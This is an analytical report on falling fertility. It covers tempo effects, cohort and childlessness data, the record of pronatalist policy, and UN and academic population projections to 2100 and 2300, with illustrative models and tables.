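The number of countries with a TFR below 1.3 fell from 21 in 2003 to five in 2008. *The End of "Lowest-Low" Fertility?* (Goldstein, Sobotka and Jasilioniene, 2009) describes this turnaround and attributes part of it to the timing of births. When postponement slows, the tempo effect shrinks and the TFR rises, even if women have no more children over their lifetimes.

The demographers John Bongaarts and Griffith Feeney had already worked out the size of this effect in 1998. In its simplest form, their formula is:

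TFR = underlying fertility × (1 − yearly increase in the average age at birth)

Underlying fertility is what the TFR would be if the timing of births were not changing. Suppose it is 1.6. If the average age at birth rises by 0.2 years every year, the TFR is 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28. If the increase slows to 0.1 years per year, the TFR rises to 1.44, and if it stops, to 1.6.

Bongaarts and Sobotka tested this explanation in *A Demographic Explanation for the Recent Rise in European Fertility* (2012). They adjusted the TFRs of ten European countries for the tempo effect and for the number of children women already had. The adjusted rates had hardly changed since the late 1990s, so slower postponement accounted for most of the rise. The TFR can be very misleading during postponement. In the Czech Republic, it fell to about 1.1 in 1999, but the women born in 1977, who turned 22 that year, went on to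 have an average of 1.74 children.

However, the end of postponement can't raise the TFR above the underlying level, and that level can fall too. Both European studies expected further increases after the recession of those years, but fertility fell again in many of the countries, and Spain's TFR was 1.16 in 2022. In the United States, the Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative think tank, finds that even the tempo-adjusted rate has been below replacement since 2016. Statistics Canada's *Declining fertility among younger generations* reports that Canadian women's higher birth rates in their thirties have not made up for the decline in their twenties.

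### Fertility at high levels of development

*Advances in development reverse fertility declines* (Myrskylä, Kohler and Billari, 2009) compared countries' fertility with their Human Development Index (HDI), a United Nations measure that combines income, education and health. Over most of the HDI range, more developed countries had lower fertility, but in data for 2005 fertility was higher again at the very top. If development caused this upturn, fertility in other countries would be likely to rise as they became richer and better educated.

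The upturn has disappeared from later data. In *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely* (2023), the economist David Weil repeated the comparison for 2019 and found that fertility stops falling at high levels of the HDI but does not rise. With data up to 2023, the demographers Guillaume Marois and Wolfgang Lutz find a clearly negative relationship between the HDI and fertility, according to *Is low fertility really an economic threat?*, an article from their research institute, IIASA. They point to unexpectedly steep declines in fertility in the Nordic countries, which many demographers had regarded as models for combining work and family.

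Spears, Hsu and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a paper listed for January 2027 in the American Economic Association's *Low Fertility* session. They fit a log-linear model, in which each equal step up the HDI goes with the same percentage fall in fertility. The model fits well, and they find no sign of a rebound at high levels of the HDI or the UN's gender equality indices. They conclude that their results challenge the fertility recoveries built into the major population projections.

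Postponement of births may have produced part of the original pattern. In 2005 many of the most developed countries were further along in the shift to later births than southern and eastern Europe, so postponement was probably lowering their TFRs by less. A comparison between countries in a single year is also weak evidence about how fertility changes as a country develops.

### What has happened to lifetime births

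Geruso and Spears avoid the problem of timing by looking at cohort fertility. Most of their data come from the Human Fertility Database, which covers mainly rich countries with good birth registers and ends with women born in 1979. Cohort fertility has fallen below 1.9 at some point in 24 of these countries. No later cohort in any of the 24 has averaged as many as 2.1 children per woman, according to their article as quoted in *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (2026), a post on the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics.

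For 19 countries, they also compare the latest cohort with the one born twenty years earlier. Cohort fertility fell in 17 of them, and the average across all 19 fell by 0.25 children. The table shows eight of the countries.

| Country | Birth years compared | Cohort fertility | Average children per mother | Childless women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1958 and 1978 | 2.20 → 1.51 | 2.44 → 1.95 | 9.6% → 22.5% |
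| Ireland | 1958 and 1978 | 2.49 → 2.02 | 2.87 → 2.38 | 13.4% → 15.4% |
| Japan | 1959 and 1979 | 1.87 → 1.48 | 2.21 → 2.03 | 15.2% → 27.3% |
| Bulgaria | 1957 and 1977 | 2.04 → 1.66 | 2.08 → 1.76 | 2.0% → 6.0% |
| Sweden | 1959 and 1979 | 2.05 → 1.92 | 2.36 → 2.23 | 13.4% → 13.9% |
| Canada | 1955 and 1975 | 1.85 → 1.80 | 2.22 → 2.22 | 16.4% → 18.8% |
| Denmark | 1959 and 1979 | 1.88 → 1.91 | 2.20 → 2.21 | 14.7% → 13.3% |
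| United States | 1958 and 1978 | 1.99 → 2.20 | 2.38 → 2.49 | 16.2% → 11.5% |

The United States is an important exception. Its cohort fertility was slightly below replacement for women born in 1958 and above it for those born in 1978. The country isn't among the 24 because its cohort fertility never fell below 1.9, so the claim that cohort fertility never recovers to replacement holds only for countries where it fell further.

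The American recovery may not last. Pew Research Center's *Is US fertility at an all-time low?* (2026) reports that the TFR reached a record low in 2024, but the number of children women had had by the end of their childbearing years did not. Using nearly fifty years of data, the statistician Allen Downey projects that, if recent patterns persist, cohort fertility will fall to unprecedented levels among women who are still young enough to have children.

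Elsewhere, too, the cohort data probably make recent fertility look higher than it is. Women born in 1979 turned 30 in 2009, so the data miss most of the decline since then. NBER's *Declining Fertility in Wealthy Nations* summarises a study of several rich countries by the economists Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine. Close to half or more of the youngest women in the study were still childless at 30. To match earlier cohorts, they would have to have unusually many children in their thirties and forties.

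### Childlessness and smaller families

Geruso and Spears ask how much of the decline comes from women having no children and how much from mothers having fewer. Cohort fertility is the product of two numbers:

cohort fertility = share of women who become mothers × average number of children per mother

They calculate the effect of childlessness by multiplying the change in the share of women who became mothers by the number of children per mother, averaged across the earlier and later cohorts. In Japan, the share who became mothers fell from 84.8 to 72.7 per cent, and the average number of children per mother was 2.12. Rising childlessness therefore accounts for 0.121 × 2.12 = 0.26 children per woman, about two-thirds of the decline in fertility. The same calculation gives about 40 per cent for Poland and 11 per cent for Ireland.

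A passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How much is childlessness the fertility problem?* (2026) attributes 37 per cent of the decline across the 19 countries to childlessness and 63 per cent to smaller families. Smaller families matter even more in India. Geruso and Spears compare the 48 districts where cohort fertility is below 2, with an average of 1.87, with the 48 where it is highest, with an average of 4.04. Childlessness explains only 6 per cent of the gap.

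In some countries, a return to replacement requires larger families, whatever happens to childlessness. *Childless or Child-fewer?* (Geruso and Spears, 2025) reports that mothers in the latest cohort had fewer than 2.1 children on average in 12 of 31 countries. In Bulgaria, cohort fertility would be only 1.76 if every woman became a mother and had as many children as Bulgarian mothers do now. If childlessness were the whole problem, it might be enough for more people to find partners and start families.

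### Policies that raise births

Governments have often raised the TFR for a few years without much effect on cohort fertility. Suppose every woman has a child at 27 and another at 30, until the government introduces a bonus in 2030 and women start having the second child at 29. In 2030, the women aged 29 and those aged 30 both have their second child, so the TFR jumps from 2 to 3. It returns to 2 the next year. If the bonus ends in 2035 and women go back to waiting until 30, the TFR drops to 1 for a year, although every woman still has two children.

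Romania is the most extreme example. From 1957 to 1966, abortion was legal and was the country's main method of birth control (Pop-Eleches, *The Supply of Birth Control Methods, Education and Fertility*, 2009). In 1966 the dictatorship severely restricted abortion and contraceptives, and the TFR nearly doubled in a year but soon began to fall again. In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Can government coerce women into having more babies?* (2026), Geruso and Spears find no sizeable, sustained rise in Romania's cohort fertility relative to that of neighbouring Bulgaria. A woman who had an unplanned child in 1968 could still avoid having another later.

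The demographer Lyman Stone disputes this in *Coercive Pronatalism Worked And Was Evil* (2026). Stone, who favours policies to raise birth rates, compares Romania with several neighbours and estimates how much of its fertile life each cohort spent under the restrictions. The most exposed women had more children than women of the same age in any of the comparison countries. Between 1966 and 1970, the rate of third births rose by 165 per cent and that of fourth births by 208 per cent. Stone acknowledges that the timing doesn't match perfectly, but the comparison is more informative than one with Bulgaria alone.

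The restrictions probably did increase lifetime births for women who spent most of their fertile years under them. They also did appalling harm, as many women died after illegal abortions and many children grew up in state orphanages. The increase did not last. Stone agrees that fertility plunged after the regime fell in 1989 and argues that such policies work only while in force.

Subsidies can also affect more than timing. In *Could a child subsidy increase long-run fertility and stability of families?*, Sorvachev and Yakovlev (2020) estimate that Russian payments introduced from 2007 raised fertility by 10 per cent in the short run and by more than 20 per cent in the long run. They also estimate that a large cohort of women had more children over their lifetimes. That is a big effect for a subsidy, but Russian women born in 1974 had only 1.61 children on average, and a 20 per cent increase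 would bring that to 1.93, still below replacement.

Most other results are smaller or less clear. Hungary spent heavily on families, but its TFR fell by 0.12 in 2024 to 1.39, the lowest in more than a decade, according to AEI's *Hungary's fertility outcomes highlight pro-natal policy limitations*. In a paper from the same American Economic Association session, Arkolakis and colleagues model the effect in South Korea of cutting the cost of educating each child by 5 per cent of income nationwide. Completed fertility rises by 7 per cent, or by 9 per cent if the government also taxes people without children to subsidise parents. If completed fertility started at 1.2, either rise would add about 0.1 children per woman.

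Policy has lowered lifetime births much more than it has raised them. In the 1970s, China campaigned for later marriage, longer gaps between births and fewer children. Sex, Drugs and Economics reports an estimate by Babiarz and colleagues that the campaign cut the TFR by almost one child, mostly through smaller families. But the government imposed severe penalties, and fertility was already falling, whereas a policy to restore replacement fertility would have to work against the trend.

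### Unmet wishes and changing gender roles

In many countries people want more children than they have. The American Spectator's *Desired Fertility Is Too Low to Avoid Depopulation*, an opinion article, puts the gap in the United States at nearly one child, because Americans want 2.5 on average and the TFR is 1.6. This exaggerates the shortfall, since postponing births can lower the TFR. *Demographic Drivers of the Post Recessionary Fertility Decline* (2024) makes a better comparison, of intended with actual births, and finds that American women who had recently finished having children had an average of 0.25 fewer than they intended.

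If people everywhere had the number of children they wanted, fertility would be much higher than it is in South Korea or Italy, but it still might not reach replacement. In a 2025 survey of 14 countries by the United Nations Population Fund and YouGov, which the Spectator article cites, the most common wish was for two children, and those who wanted one or none mostly offset those who wanted more. An average of about two children is slightly below replacement, even if everyone has the number they want.

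The number of children people want can also fall. After the recession of 2007–2009, American teenagers and women in their early twenties intended to have about 0.15 fewer children than earlier cohorts did. Surveys also don't measure what people would give up to have another child. Kearney and Levine (2025), in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, conclude that short-term changes in prices and incomes can't explain the widespread decline, and suggest that parenthood has become less important to adults relative to other things. If they are right, a stronger economy alone won't reverse the decline.

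Changes in gender roles might raise fertility more in the countries where it is lowest. *Babies and the Macroeconomy* (Goldin 2024) compares six countries that developed gradually, including Sweden, France and the United States, with six that grew very rapidly after the 1950s, including Italy, Japan and South Korea. In the second group, women's opportunities changed faster than men's habits. Women took paid jobs but still did most of the housework and childcare, and many had fewer children as a result. Fertility was higher in this group than in the first until the 1980s, when it fell well below the first group's level.

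On this theory, fertility could rise in Japan or South Korea as men do more at home. But the six countries in Goldin's first group, where couples already share the work more equally, all now have TFRs below two, so they are below replacement too. Catching up with them would be a real but partial rebound for South Korea, and their fertility has been falling since about 2010.

### The baby boom

The baby boom is the best historical reason to doubt forecasts of permanently low fertility. Between the world wars, fertility was near or below replacement in many rich countries. In 1945 the demographer Frank Notestein described their populations as in "incipient decline". He thought that only drastic policies "of an essentially totalitarian kind" could easily reverse the decline (Weil 2024, *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely*, an update of the 2023 paper).

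Fertility then rose without any such policies. In many countries the rise partly made up for births lost during the war, but in the United States it went far beyond that and lasted until the mid-1960s. The American TFR rose from about 2.2 in the late 1930s to about 3.7 at its peak. The same percentage increase today would take a country from 1.3 to about 2.2.

*Sex, Drugs and Economics* attributes the baby boom to a fairly unique set of circumstances that are unlikely to recur. That may be true, but demographers in 1945 didn't foresee those circumstances, and economists still don't agree on what caused the boom. *Economic Theories of Fertility Choice* (Hannusch and Yum, 2026) reviews several theories. This disagreement makes it hard to be confident that nothing similar will happen again.

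The baby boom is a weaker precedent for a lasting recovery. It began when fertility was much higher than it is in South Korea or Italy today, and by the 1970s fertility had fallen below replacement in much of the rich world. A similar boom would make the population larger for a long time, but it would not stop the decline unless later generations also replaced themselves.

### Does anything push fertility towards replacement?

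For most of history, something did keep fertility close to replacement. World population grew from about 231 million to 438 million between the years 1 and 1500, which is only about 1 per cent per generation. Weil explains this with the theory that Thomas Malthus published in 1798. It has two parts:

- When the population grows, each person has less land and becomes poorer.
- When people become poorer, more of them die and they have fewer children.

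Population growth therefore stopped itself. After a plague, the process worked in reverse. The survivors had more land, became richer and had more surviving children, so the population recovered.

Weil argues that neither part works in rich countries now. Their incomes depend much less on land, so a smaller population doesn't make people much richer. And as incomes have risen, people have had fewer children. Fertility fell because of many separate changes, including better contraception, urbanisation and new opportunities for women. It would be a coincidence if together they brought fertility to exactly the level at which each generation replaces itself.

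Weil finds little support for the idea that two is the natural number of children. Of American women born in 1960, who had two children on average, only 35 per cent had exactly two. Wanting one boy and one girl would not lead to an average of two either. If every couple kept having children until they had both, the average would be three, because after the first child it takes two more births on average to get the other sex.

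The UN used to assume that fertility would return to replacement. In 1992 it projected that Japan's TFR would rise from 1.5 to 1.7 by 2020 and 2.1 by 2050. Japan's TFR instead fell to 1.36 by 2019. The UN no longer assumed a return to replacement in its 2022 projections. In those simulations, Japan had roughly a 5 per cent chance of a TFR above 2.1 in 2100, and South Korea had a smaller chance.

Government policy could be a new mechanism for a rebound. Weil notes that the number of countries with policies to raise births rose from 19 in 1986 to 55 in 2015. But this response is weak at present and may stay weak for a political reason. More births mean more children to support, while the number of old people stays the same. Weil calculates that if South Korea's fertility rose to replacement, consumption per person would be lower for about forty years than under the UN's projection. Older voters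 would bear most of that loss and see little of the benefit.

Inherited differences in fertility could also cause a rebound, without any policy, if some groups have more children than others for generations. Weil's argument doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only the effects of changing economic and social conditions.

### No rebound has lasted, but could one?

The record of the 24 countries is consistent with a small chance of recovery. If each country had an independent 12 per cent chance of returning to 2.1, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that none did. The countries are not independent, because the same social changes affected many of them at once, so they provide even less evidence about what is possible.

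The record is also short, since many of these countries have only two or three decades of cohorts since their fertility first fell below 1.9. Suppose a country has a 10 per cent chance of returning to replacement in any 25-year period. It will probably still be below replacement after 75 years, but the chance that it returns at least once within 300 years is 72 per cent. The 10 per cent is only illustrative, and a return might not last. But the example shows why a record that justifies low fertility in a forecast to 2100 is much weaker evidence about 2400.

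Geruso and Spears think low fertility is likely to persist but don't claim that it must. In *Immer weniger Babies*, the blogger asator quotes their discussion of much larger changes than governments have tried, which would make parenthood fairer and easier to combine with other aims in life. Geruso and Spears write that we can't tell from past policies whether such changes would work, because those policies were small. They also see no reason to assume that societies will choose to make such large changes.

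## How much do lower birth rates change the numbers up to 2100?

If every country's fertility were half a child lower, world population would be about 8 per cent smaller than the UN projects for 2050 and almost a third smaller in 2100. These results are for the UN's low-fertility scenario and come from Nater's *UN population scenarios* (2024), an article for the advocacy group Population Connection. According to the United Nations' *Methodology Report World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), the total fertility rate in this scenario is 0.25 children below the medium scenario from 2024 to 2028, 0.4 below from 2029 to 2033, and 0.5 below from 2034 on. The high-fertility scenario raises the rate by the same amounts.

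| | World TFR in 2100 | Population in 2050 (billions) | Population in 2100 (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low scenario | 1.36 | 8.9 | just under 7 |
| Medium scenario | 1.8 | 9.7 | 10.2 |
| High scenario | 2.32 | 10.4 | 14.4 |
| 80 per cent interval | | about 9.4 to 9.9 | about 9.4 to 11.0 |
| 95 per cent interval | | about 9.3 to 10.0 | 9.0 to 11.4 |

Only the 95 per cent interval for 2100 is the UN's own figure. The 80 per cent interval for that year assumes that the simulated populations follow a bell curve. The intervals for 2050 assume a margin of 4 per cent either way, the margin the UN Population Division gives for the 126 countries still growing in 2054.

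### Why the low scenario is far outside the interval

The low scenario ends about 2 billion people below the bottom of the 95 per cent interval. It lowers fertility in every country at once and keeps it lower for the rest of the century. In the UN's simulations, fertility turns out lower than expected in some countries and higher in others, so the errors partly cancel out. For the 126 growing countries, the average TFR in 2100 is about 1.4 in the low scenario, compared with 1.77 at the bottom of the 95 per cent interval. The low scenario also starts from a world TFR of 2.00 in 2024, which is lower than even Fernández-Villaverde's estimates.

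The bottom of the interval may still be too high. The UN lets countries' fertility errors move together, but the extra correlation depends only on whether two countries share a border, are in the same region of a continent, or had the same coloniser after 1945. Colombia, Tunisia and Thailand have none of these in common. If one cause is lowering fertility in all three, the simulations probably give it too little weight. They also leave out errors in the starting population, although the latest census for 23 countries and areas is from before 2009.

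### Why 2050 changes so little

About two-thirds of the people who will be alive in 2050 are alive already. If births were 10 per cent lower every year until then, world population in 2050 would be only about 3 per cent smaller.

The UN attributes 79 per cent of world population growth through 2054 to momentum and 19 per cent to falling death rates. Fertility contributes almost nothing, because the world total fertility rate stays close to replacement level over that period.

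The 79 per cent figure assumes replacement fertility, and some of this growth from momentum won't happen if fertility is lower. In the low scenario, the world gains about 0.7 billion people by 2050 instead of 1.5 billion. The difference is roughly half of the growth to mid-century but only 8 per cent of the total population.

### Three kinds of news

News of falling births can mean three different things for a forecast:

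- **Fertility is already lower than the UN thought.** Colombia's birth counts, a third below the UN's figure, are mostly news of this kind.
- **Fertility is falling faster than the UN expected.** A new survey showing a steeper decline in Nigeria would be an example.
- **Fertility will settle at a lower level.** Finland's decline since 2010, in a country where fertility was already low, is evidence for this.

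A simple model can show how much each would change the world total. It takes the medium scenario as given and calculates only the difference that lower fertility makes. It assumes that:

- every woman has her children at age 30;
- in the medium scenario, the world TFR falls in a straight line from 2.25 in 2025 to 1.80 in 2100;
- births in the medium scenario stay at 132 million a year until 2055, then fall steadily to 110 million in 2100;
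- 95 per cent of the people who are never born would otherwise have been alive in 2050 or 2100;
- death rates are the same as in the medium scenario.

Since mothers are 30, births in any year depend on that year's TFR and on births thirty years earlier:

births ÷ medium births = (TFR ÷ medium TFR) × (births ÷ medium births, 30 years earlier)

Suppose the TFR in 2080 is 1.80 instead of 1.92, which is 6 per cent lower. If births in 2050 were 14 per cent lower, there would also be 14 per cent fewer mothers in 2080. Births in 2080 would then be 0.94 × 0.86 = 0.81 of the medium figure, or about 20 per cent lower.

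In the model, the new population peak comes when the number of missing births per year equals the medium scenario's annual growth, which falls from about 37 million people in 2050 to zero in 2084.

When tested on the UN's low scenario, the model gives 9.0 billion people in 2050 and 7.1 billion in 2100, compared with the UN's 8.9 billion and just under 7 billion. It slightly understates the effect of lower birth rates, partly because many women have children before 30.

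The next table shows the fertility paths. All of them are straight lines between the dates shown.

| | TFR in 2025 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium scenario | 2.25 | 2.10 | 1.80 |
| Lower start | 2.20 | 2.07 | 1.80 |
| Faster decline | 2.25 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Lower long-run level | 2.25 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| All three | 2.20 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The lower start uses the world TFR that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick claim for 2026. In the faster decline, the TFR falls by 0.18 children per decade, which is three times the UN's pace but well below the 0.3 per decade since 1990. This brings it to almost the same level in 2050 as IHME's forecast. The lower long-run level is slightly below IHME's forecast of 1.59 for 2100.

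| | Births in 2050 (millions) | Births in 2100 (millions) | Population in 2050 (billions) | Population in 2100 (billions) | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium scenario | 132 | 110 | 9.7 | 10.2 | 2084 |
| Lower start | 130 | 107 | 9.6 | 10.0 | about 2082 |
| Faster decline | 113 | 92 | 9.4 | 9.0 | mid-2060s |
| Lower long-run level | 126 | 81 | 9.6 | 9.3 | about 2070 |
| All three | 94 | 57 | 9.2 | 7.5 | early 2050s |

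A faster decline in fertility shifts the peak the most, making it nearly two decades earlier, because it reduces births soonest. Fewer girls born before 2050 also means fewer mothers by 2080. The UN thinks the peak will probably come between the mid-2060s and 2100, so this path is at the early end of its range. For the peak to come in the 2050s, as Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick forecast, fertility would have to fall faster and also to a lower level.

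A lower long-run fertility level reduces the population in 2100 less than a faster fertility decline does, but it reduces births in that year more. There are 81 million births instead of 92 million, and births are falling faster. A forecast that stops at 2100 therefore shows only part of the difference.

The lower start has the smallest effect, but only because the change is small. If the world TFR were now 0.3 below the UN's estimate and the gap closed slowly by 2100, there would be about 1.3 billion fewer people in 2100, a larger reduction than the faster decline produces. For a gap that large, the UN would have to be overestimating births by almost 18 million a year, but the shortfall in the 37 countries with recent data is only about 1.65 million.

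The effect also depends on which countries have lower long-run fertility. In the 63 countries whose populations have already peaked, the UN's projected rebound raises the average TFR in 2100 by only a quarter of a child compared with constant fertility. These countries will have 6.7 per cent of the world's births by then, so even if their births were a third lower than the UN projects, world births would be only about 2 per cent lower.

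### How much depends on sub-Saharan Africa

The population tables from the United Nations make it possible to separate sub-Saharan Africa from the rest of the world.

| Population on 1 January (billions) | 2024 | 2054 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 1.23 | 2.21 | 3.34 |
| Rest of the world | 6.90 | 7.59 | 6.84 |
| World | 8.13 | 9.80 | 10.19 |

In the medium scenario, the population outside sub-Saharan Africa is slightly smaller in 2100 than in 2024. All of the world's net growth over that period comes from sub-Saharan Africa, so the date when world population peaks depends heavily on how long growth there exceeds decline elsewhere.

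IntelliNews' *World population set to peak decades sooner than previously projected* reports that the UN expects the total fertility rate for the whole of Africa to fall from just under four to below three by 2050. If fertility in sub-Saharan Africa were instead a tenth below the UN's path from now on, births there would be 10 per cent lower at first, 19 per cent lower after thirty years and 27 per cent lower after sixty. The gap would grow because there would also be fewer mothers. The region would have about 0.6 billion fewer people in 2100, assuming it would otherwise have had 42 million births a year until 2055 and 50 million a year after that, which is roughly the number needed to reach 3.3 billion people. World population would peak about nine years earlier.

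If fertility were a tenth lower everywhere except sub-Saharan Africa, there would be about 0.9 billion fewer people in 2100. Sub-Saharan Africa has 15 per cent of the world's people today, but it would account for about 40 per cent of the effect on world population in 2100 if fertility changed by the same percentage everywhere.

The UN's 95 per cent interval for the region's population in 2100 runs from 2.7 to 4.5 billion, or from about 0.6 billion below the medium scenario to 1.2 billion above it. In the simulations, the population is therefore more likely to end up far above the medium scenario than far below it. A stalled decline in fertility, as in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, could raise the world total by more than a faster decline would lower it.

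### Do projections to 2100 deserve any confidence?

Some scholars think such calculations are a poor basis for worry about either growth or decline. In *Don't Panic*, a response to public alarm about depopulation, the demographers Stevenson, Clark and colleagues (2025) argue that a projection is accurate if future birth, death and migration rates are known, but that nobody can fully anticipate economic shifts, political changes or how later generations will respond to them. The further ahead a projection goes, the less accurate it is likely to be.

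The historian Nils Gilman argues in *The Future Has No Data* that any projection more than a few decades ahead needs assumptions about the choices of women who have not been born. There are no data on these women, so he concludes that the assumptions reflect the forecaster's hopes and fears, and he calls long-range projections "ideological documents". His examples include errors in both directions. In 1947 leading American demographers published forecasts to 1975 that missed the baby boom, which had already begun. The UN once projected 800 million people in Nigeria in 2100 and now projects 477 million.

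The problem of unborn mothers hardly affects forecasts for 2050, because nearly everyone alive then is already alive today or will be born to a woman who is. It is serious for forecasts for 2100, because in the simple model about half of the people alive that year are children of women born after 2025.

Gilman is also partly right about the hopes behind the assumptions. The UN Population Division says its projected rebound is consistent with expecting continued progress towards gender equality, which should make it easier for people to have the children they want. But the UN bases the size of the rebound on records of past fertility, which are some evidence, though weak, of how many children women not yet born will have in the 2080s. Earlier generations of women were also unborn when fertility began to fall in their countries, and most of them went on to have smaller families than their mothers.

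Anyone who plans for pensions or estimates future carbon emissions needs some figure for future population, even if they reject all long-range projections. Using today's population, or assuming growth will continue without estimating how much, is also a forecast, and usually a worse one than a long-range projection.

Even a very uncertain central estimate can be wrong in a known direction. Suppose a forecast for 2100 is 10.2 billion, give or take 1.2 billion, and better data then show that the world TFR today is 2.20 instead of 2.25. The new data don't reduce the uncertainty about fertility in the 2080s, so the range stays about as wide. But its centre should move down by about 0.2 billion, unless there is some reason to expect higher fertility later.

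By the same reasoning, forecasters should also correct for known errors in the other direction, such as the UN model's slightly low forecasts for countries with fertility at or above replacement. Correcting only for the unexpectedly low births in places like Colombia and Thailand will make the forecast too low.

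## What happens after 2100 if fertility stays below replacement?

If the world's total fertility rate (TFR) stayed at 1.5, population would eventually fall by about two-thirds every century. A short formula gives this result and reproduces much of the detailed projections beyond 2100. Those projections differ mainly in the long-run TFR that demographers assume.

### The arithmetic of decline

Suppose that birth and death rates stay constant. Each generation then differs in size from the one before by the same ratio:

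r = TFR ÷ replacement fertility

With a TFR of 1.5 and replacement fertility of 2.1, r is 0.714. The children's generation is 71 per cent as large as their parents', and the grandchildren's is 0.714 × 0.714, or 51 per cent. After n generations:

size of the generation = starting size × rⁿ

Numbers halve when rⁿ = 0.5. With r = 0.714, that takes n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.714 = 2.06 generations, or about 62 years if a generation lasts 30 years. A tenfold fall takes ln 0.1 ÷ ln 0.714 = 6.84 generations, or about 205 years.

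The same ratio gives the number of people who will ever be born after the present generation. Call this number S, measured in multiples of the present generation:

S = r + r² + r³ + …

Multiplying every term by r gives the same series without its first term, so rS = S − r. Solving for S:

S = r ÷ (1 − r) = TFR ÷ (replacement fertility − TFR)

At a TFR of 1.5, S is 1.5 ÷ 0.6 = 2.5. In the UN's medium scenario, about 3.5 billion people are born between 2070 and 2100. If the TFR were 1.5 from then on, 2.5 times as many people, or about 8.8 billion, would be born in all later generations together, however long the decline lasted.

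| Constant TFR | r | Years to halve | Years to fall tenfold | All later births, as a multiple of the present generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.95 | 426 | 1,416 | 20 |
| 1.8 | 0.86 | 135 | 448 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 62 | 205 | 2.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.57 | 37 | 123 | 1.3 |
| 1.0 | 0.48 | 28 | 93 | 0.9 |

The formula applies to births from the start, but to the whole population only after population momentum has run out. Its results are sensitive to the replacement level when fertility is just below it. If almost no girls die before adulthood, replacement fertility is closer to 2.05, and halving at a TFR of 1.8 takes 160 years instead of 135. At a TFR of 1.5, the increase is smaller, from 62 years to 67.

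### Projections to 2300

In the medium scenario of the United Nations' *World Population to 2300* (2004), world population peaks at 9.2 billion in 2075, dips to 8.4 billion in 2175 and rises again to 9.0 billion in 2300. Population stays this stable because the scenario assumes that each country's total fertility rate (TFR) falls below replacement, stays there for up to a century and then returns to replacement by 2175 at the latest. The UN acknowledged that decline would be inevitable if the TFR stayed at 1.85, the level to which it expected countries to fall.

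In the UN's low scenario, fertility does not return to replacement. The total fertility rate ends at 1.85, and the population falls to 2.3 billion in 2300. It eventually shrinks by 0.32 per cent a year, close to the 0.34 per cent that the formula gives if replacement fertility is 2.05. In the high scenario, the total fertility rate ends at 2.35 and the population reaches 36.4 billion in 2300.

The UN stressed that these scenarios were meant to show where existing trends would lead and were "not forecasts". The medium scenario was already too low after two decades. It had 7.85 billion people in 2025, almost 0.4 billion fewer than the UN now estimates.

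Basten, Lutz and Scherbov (2013), in *Very long range global population scenarios to 2300*, objected that the UN's lowest long-run TFR was higher than Europe's had been for thirty years. They used a much wider range, from 0.75 to 2.5. The low end is about the level in several large Chinese cities. In their scenarios, regions with low fertility reach the chosen TFR by 2030 and all others by 2050, after which the TFR stays constant. The table shows their results for a maximum life expectancy of 100 years.

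| Long-run TFR | Population in 2100 (billions) | 2200 | 2300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3.6 | 0.15 | less than 0.005 |
| 1.00 | 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| 1.25 | 5.6 | 1.2 | 0.20 |
| 1.50 | 6.9 | 2.7 | 0.87 |
| 1.75 | 8.5 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| 2.00 | 10.4 | 10.9 | 10.2 |
| 2.25 | 12.6 | 20.1 | 29.3 |
| 2.50 | 15.2 | 35.6 | 77.5 |

At a TFR of 1.5, the population falls by 67 per cent between 2200 and 2300, exactly the fall the formula gives. The dates in the lower scenarios are probably too early. The 1.5 scenario assumes that the world TFR reaches 1.5 by 2050, but the UN expects 2.1 in that year and IHME expects 1.83.

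Basten and colleagues gave no probabilities because they thought too little was known about living conditions and technology after 2100. In *Probabilistic population forecasting*, Raftery and Ševčíková (2023) gave probabilities by extending the UN's statistical model to 2300, partly because estimates of the damage from carbon emissions require population figures that far ahead.

Raftery and Ševčíková's first results had a 95 per cent interval of 1.66 to 2.23 for the world TFR in 2300. According to Rennert, Prest and Pizer (2021), who used the projections to estimate climate damages, a panel of nine demographers found this interval too narrow and suggested 1.2 as a more plausible lower bound. Raftery and Ševčíková then added a worldwide random walk to the model. This is a random change in fertility that affects every country at once and accumulates over time, so it doesn't cancel out in the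 world total as national deviations do.

In the median projection, according to Nater (2023), in *Between 2 and 26 billion?*, the world has 11.1 billion people in 2100, 10.4 billion in 2200 and 7.5 billion in 2300. The intervals for 2300 are very wide:

| Probability | Population in 2300 (billions) |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 2.8 to 20.5 |
| 95 per cent | 2.3 to 25.8 |
| 98 per cent | 1.7 to 33.9 |

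An updated version of Raftery and Ševčíková's projection would probably have a lower median, because they started from the UN's 2019 edition and the UN has since reduced its projection for 2100 from 10.9 to 10.2 billion. Population would also keep falling from 7.5 billion if the TFR stayed at its 2300 median of 1.72, reaching about 4 billion by 2400.

The probability that fertility will still be low is easy to overstate. *Long-term population projections* cites Raftery and Ševčíková's estimate of a 90 per cent chance that world fertility is below replacement in 2250 and again in 2300. Geruso and Spears, in *With a Whimper*, describe the same result as a 90 per cent chance that it remains below replacement until 2300. That is a stronger claim, since fertility could rise above replacement in 2150 and fall below it again by 2250.

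The lower end of the population interval depends on a judgement about how people would react to decline. Raftery and Ševčíková assumed that the world TFR would not drop below 1.2 or stay that low for long. They calculated that a TFR of 1.2 from 2250 onwards would shrink the population by about 40 per cent per generation and 98 per cent in two centuries, and thought it at least plausible that people would act well before then. They may be right, but their interval is not independent evidence that a collapse to very small numbers is unlikely, because they largely excluded that outcome when they built the model.

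### Longer lives delay the decline

Basten and colleagues also varied life expectancy. These are their results for a TFR of 1.5.

| Maximum life expectancy | Population in 2200 (billions) | Population in 2300 (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 years | 2.3 | 0.72 |
| 100 years | 2.7 | 0.87 |
| 120 years | 2.9 | 1.14 |

With a maximum of 120 years instead of 90, the population in 2300 is 58 per cent larger. But at this TFR it shrinks by about 1.1 per cent a year, so 30 extra years of life delay the decline by only about 40 years.

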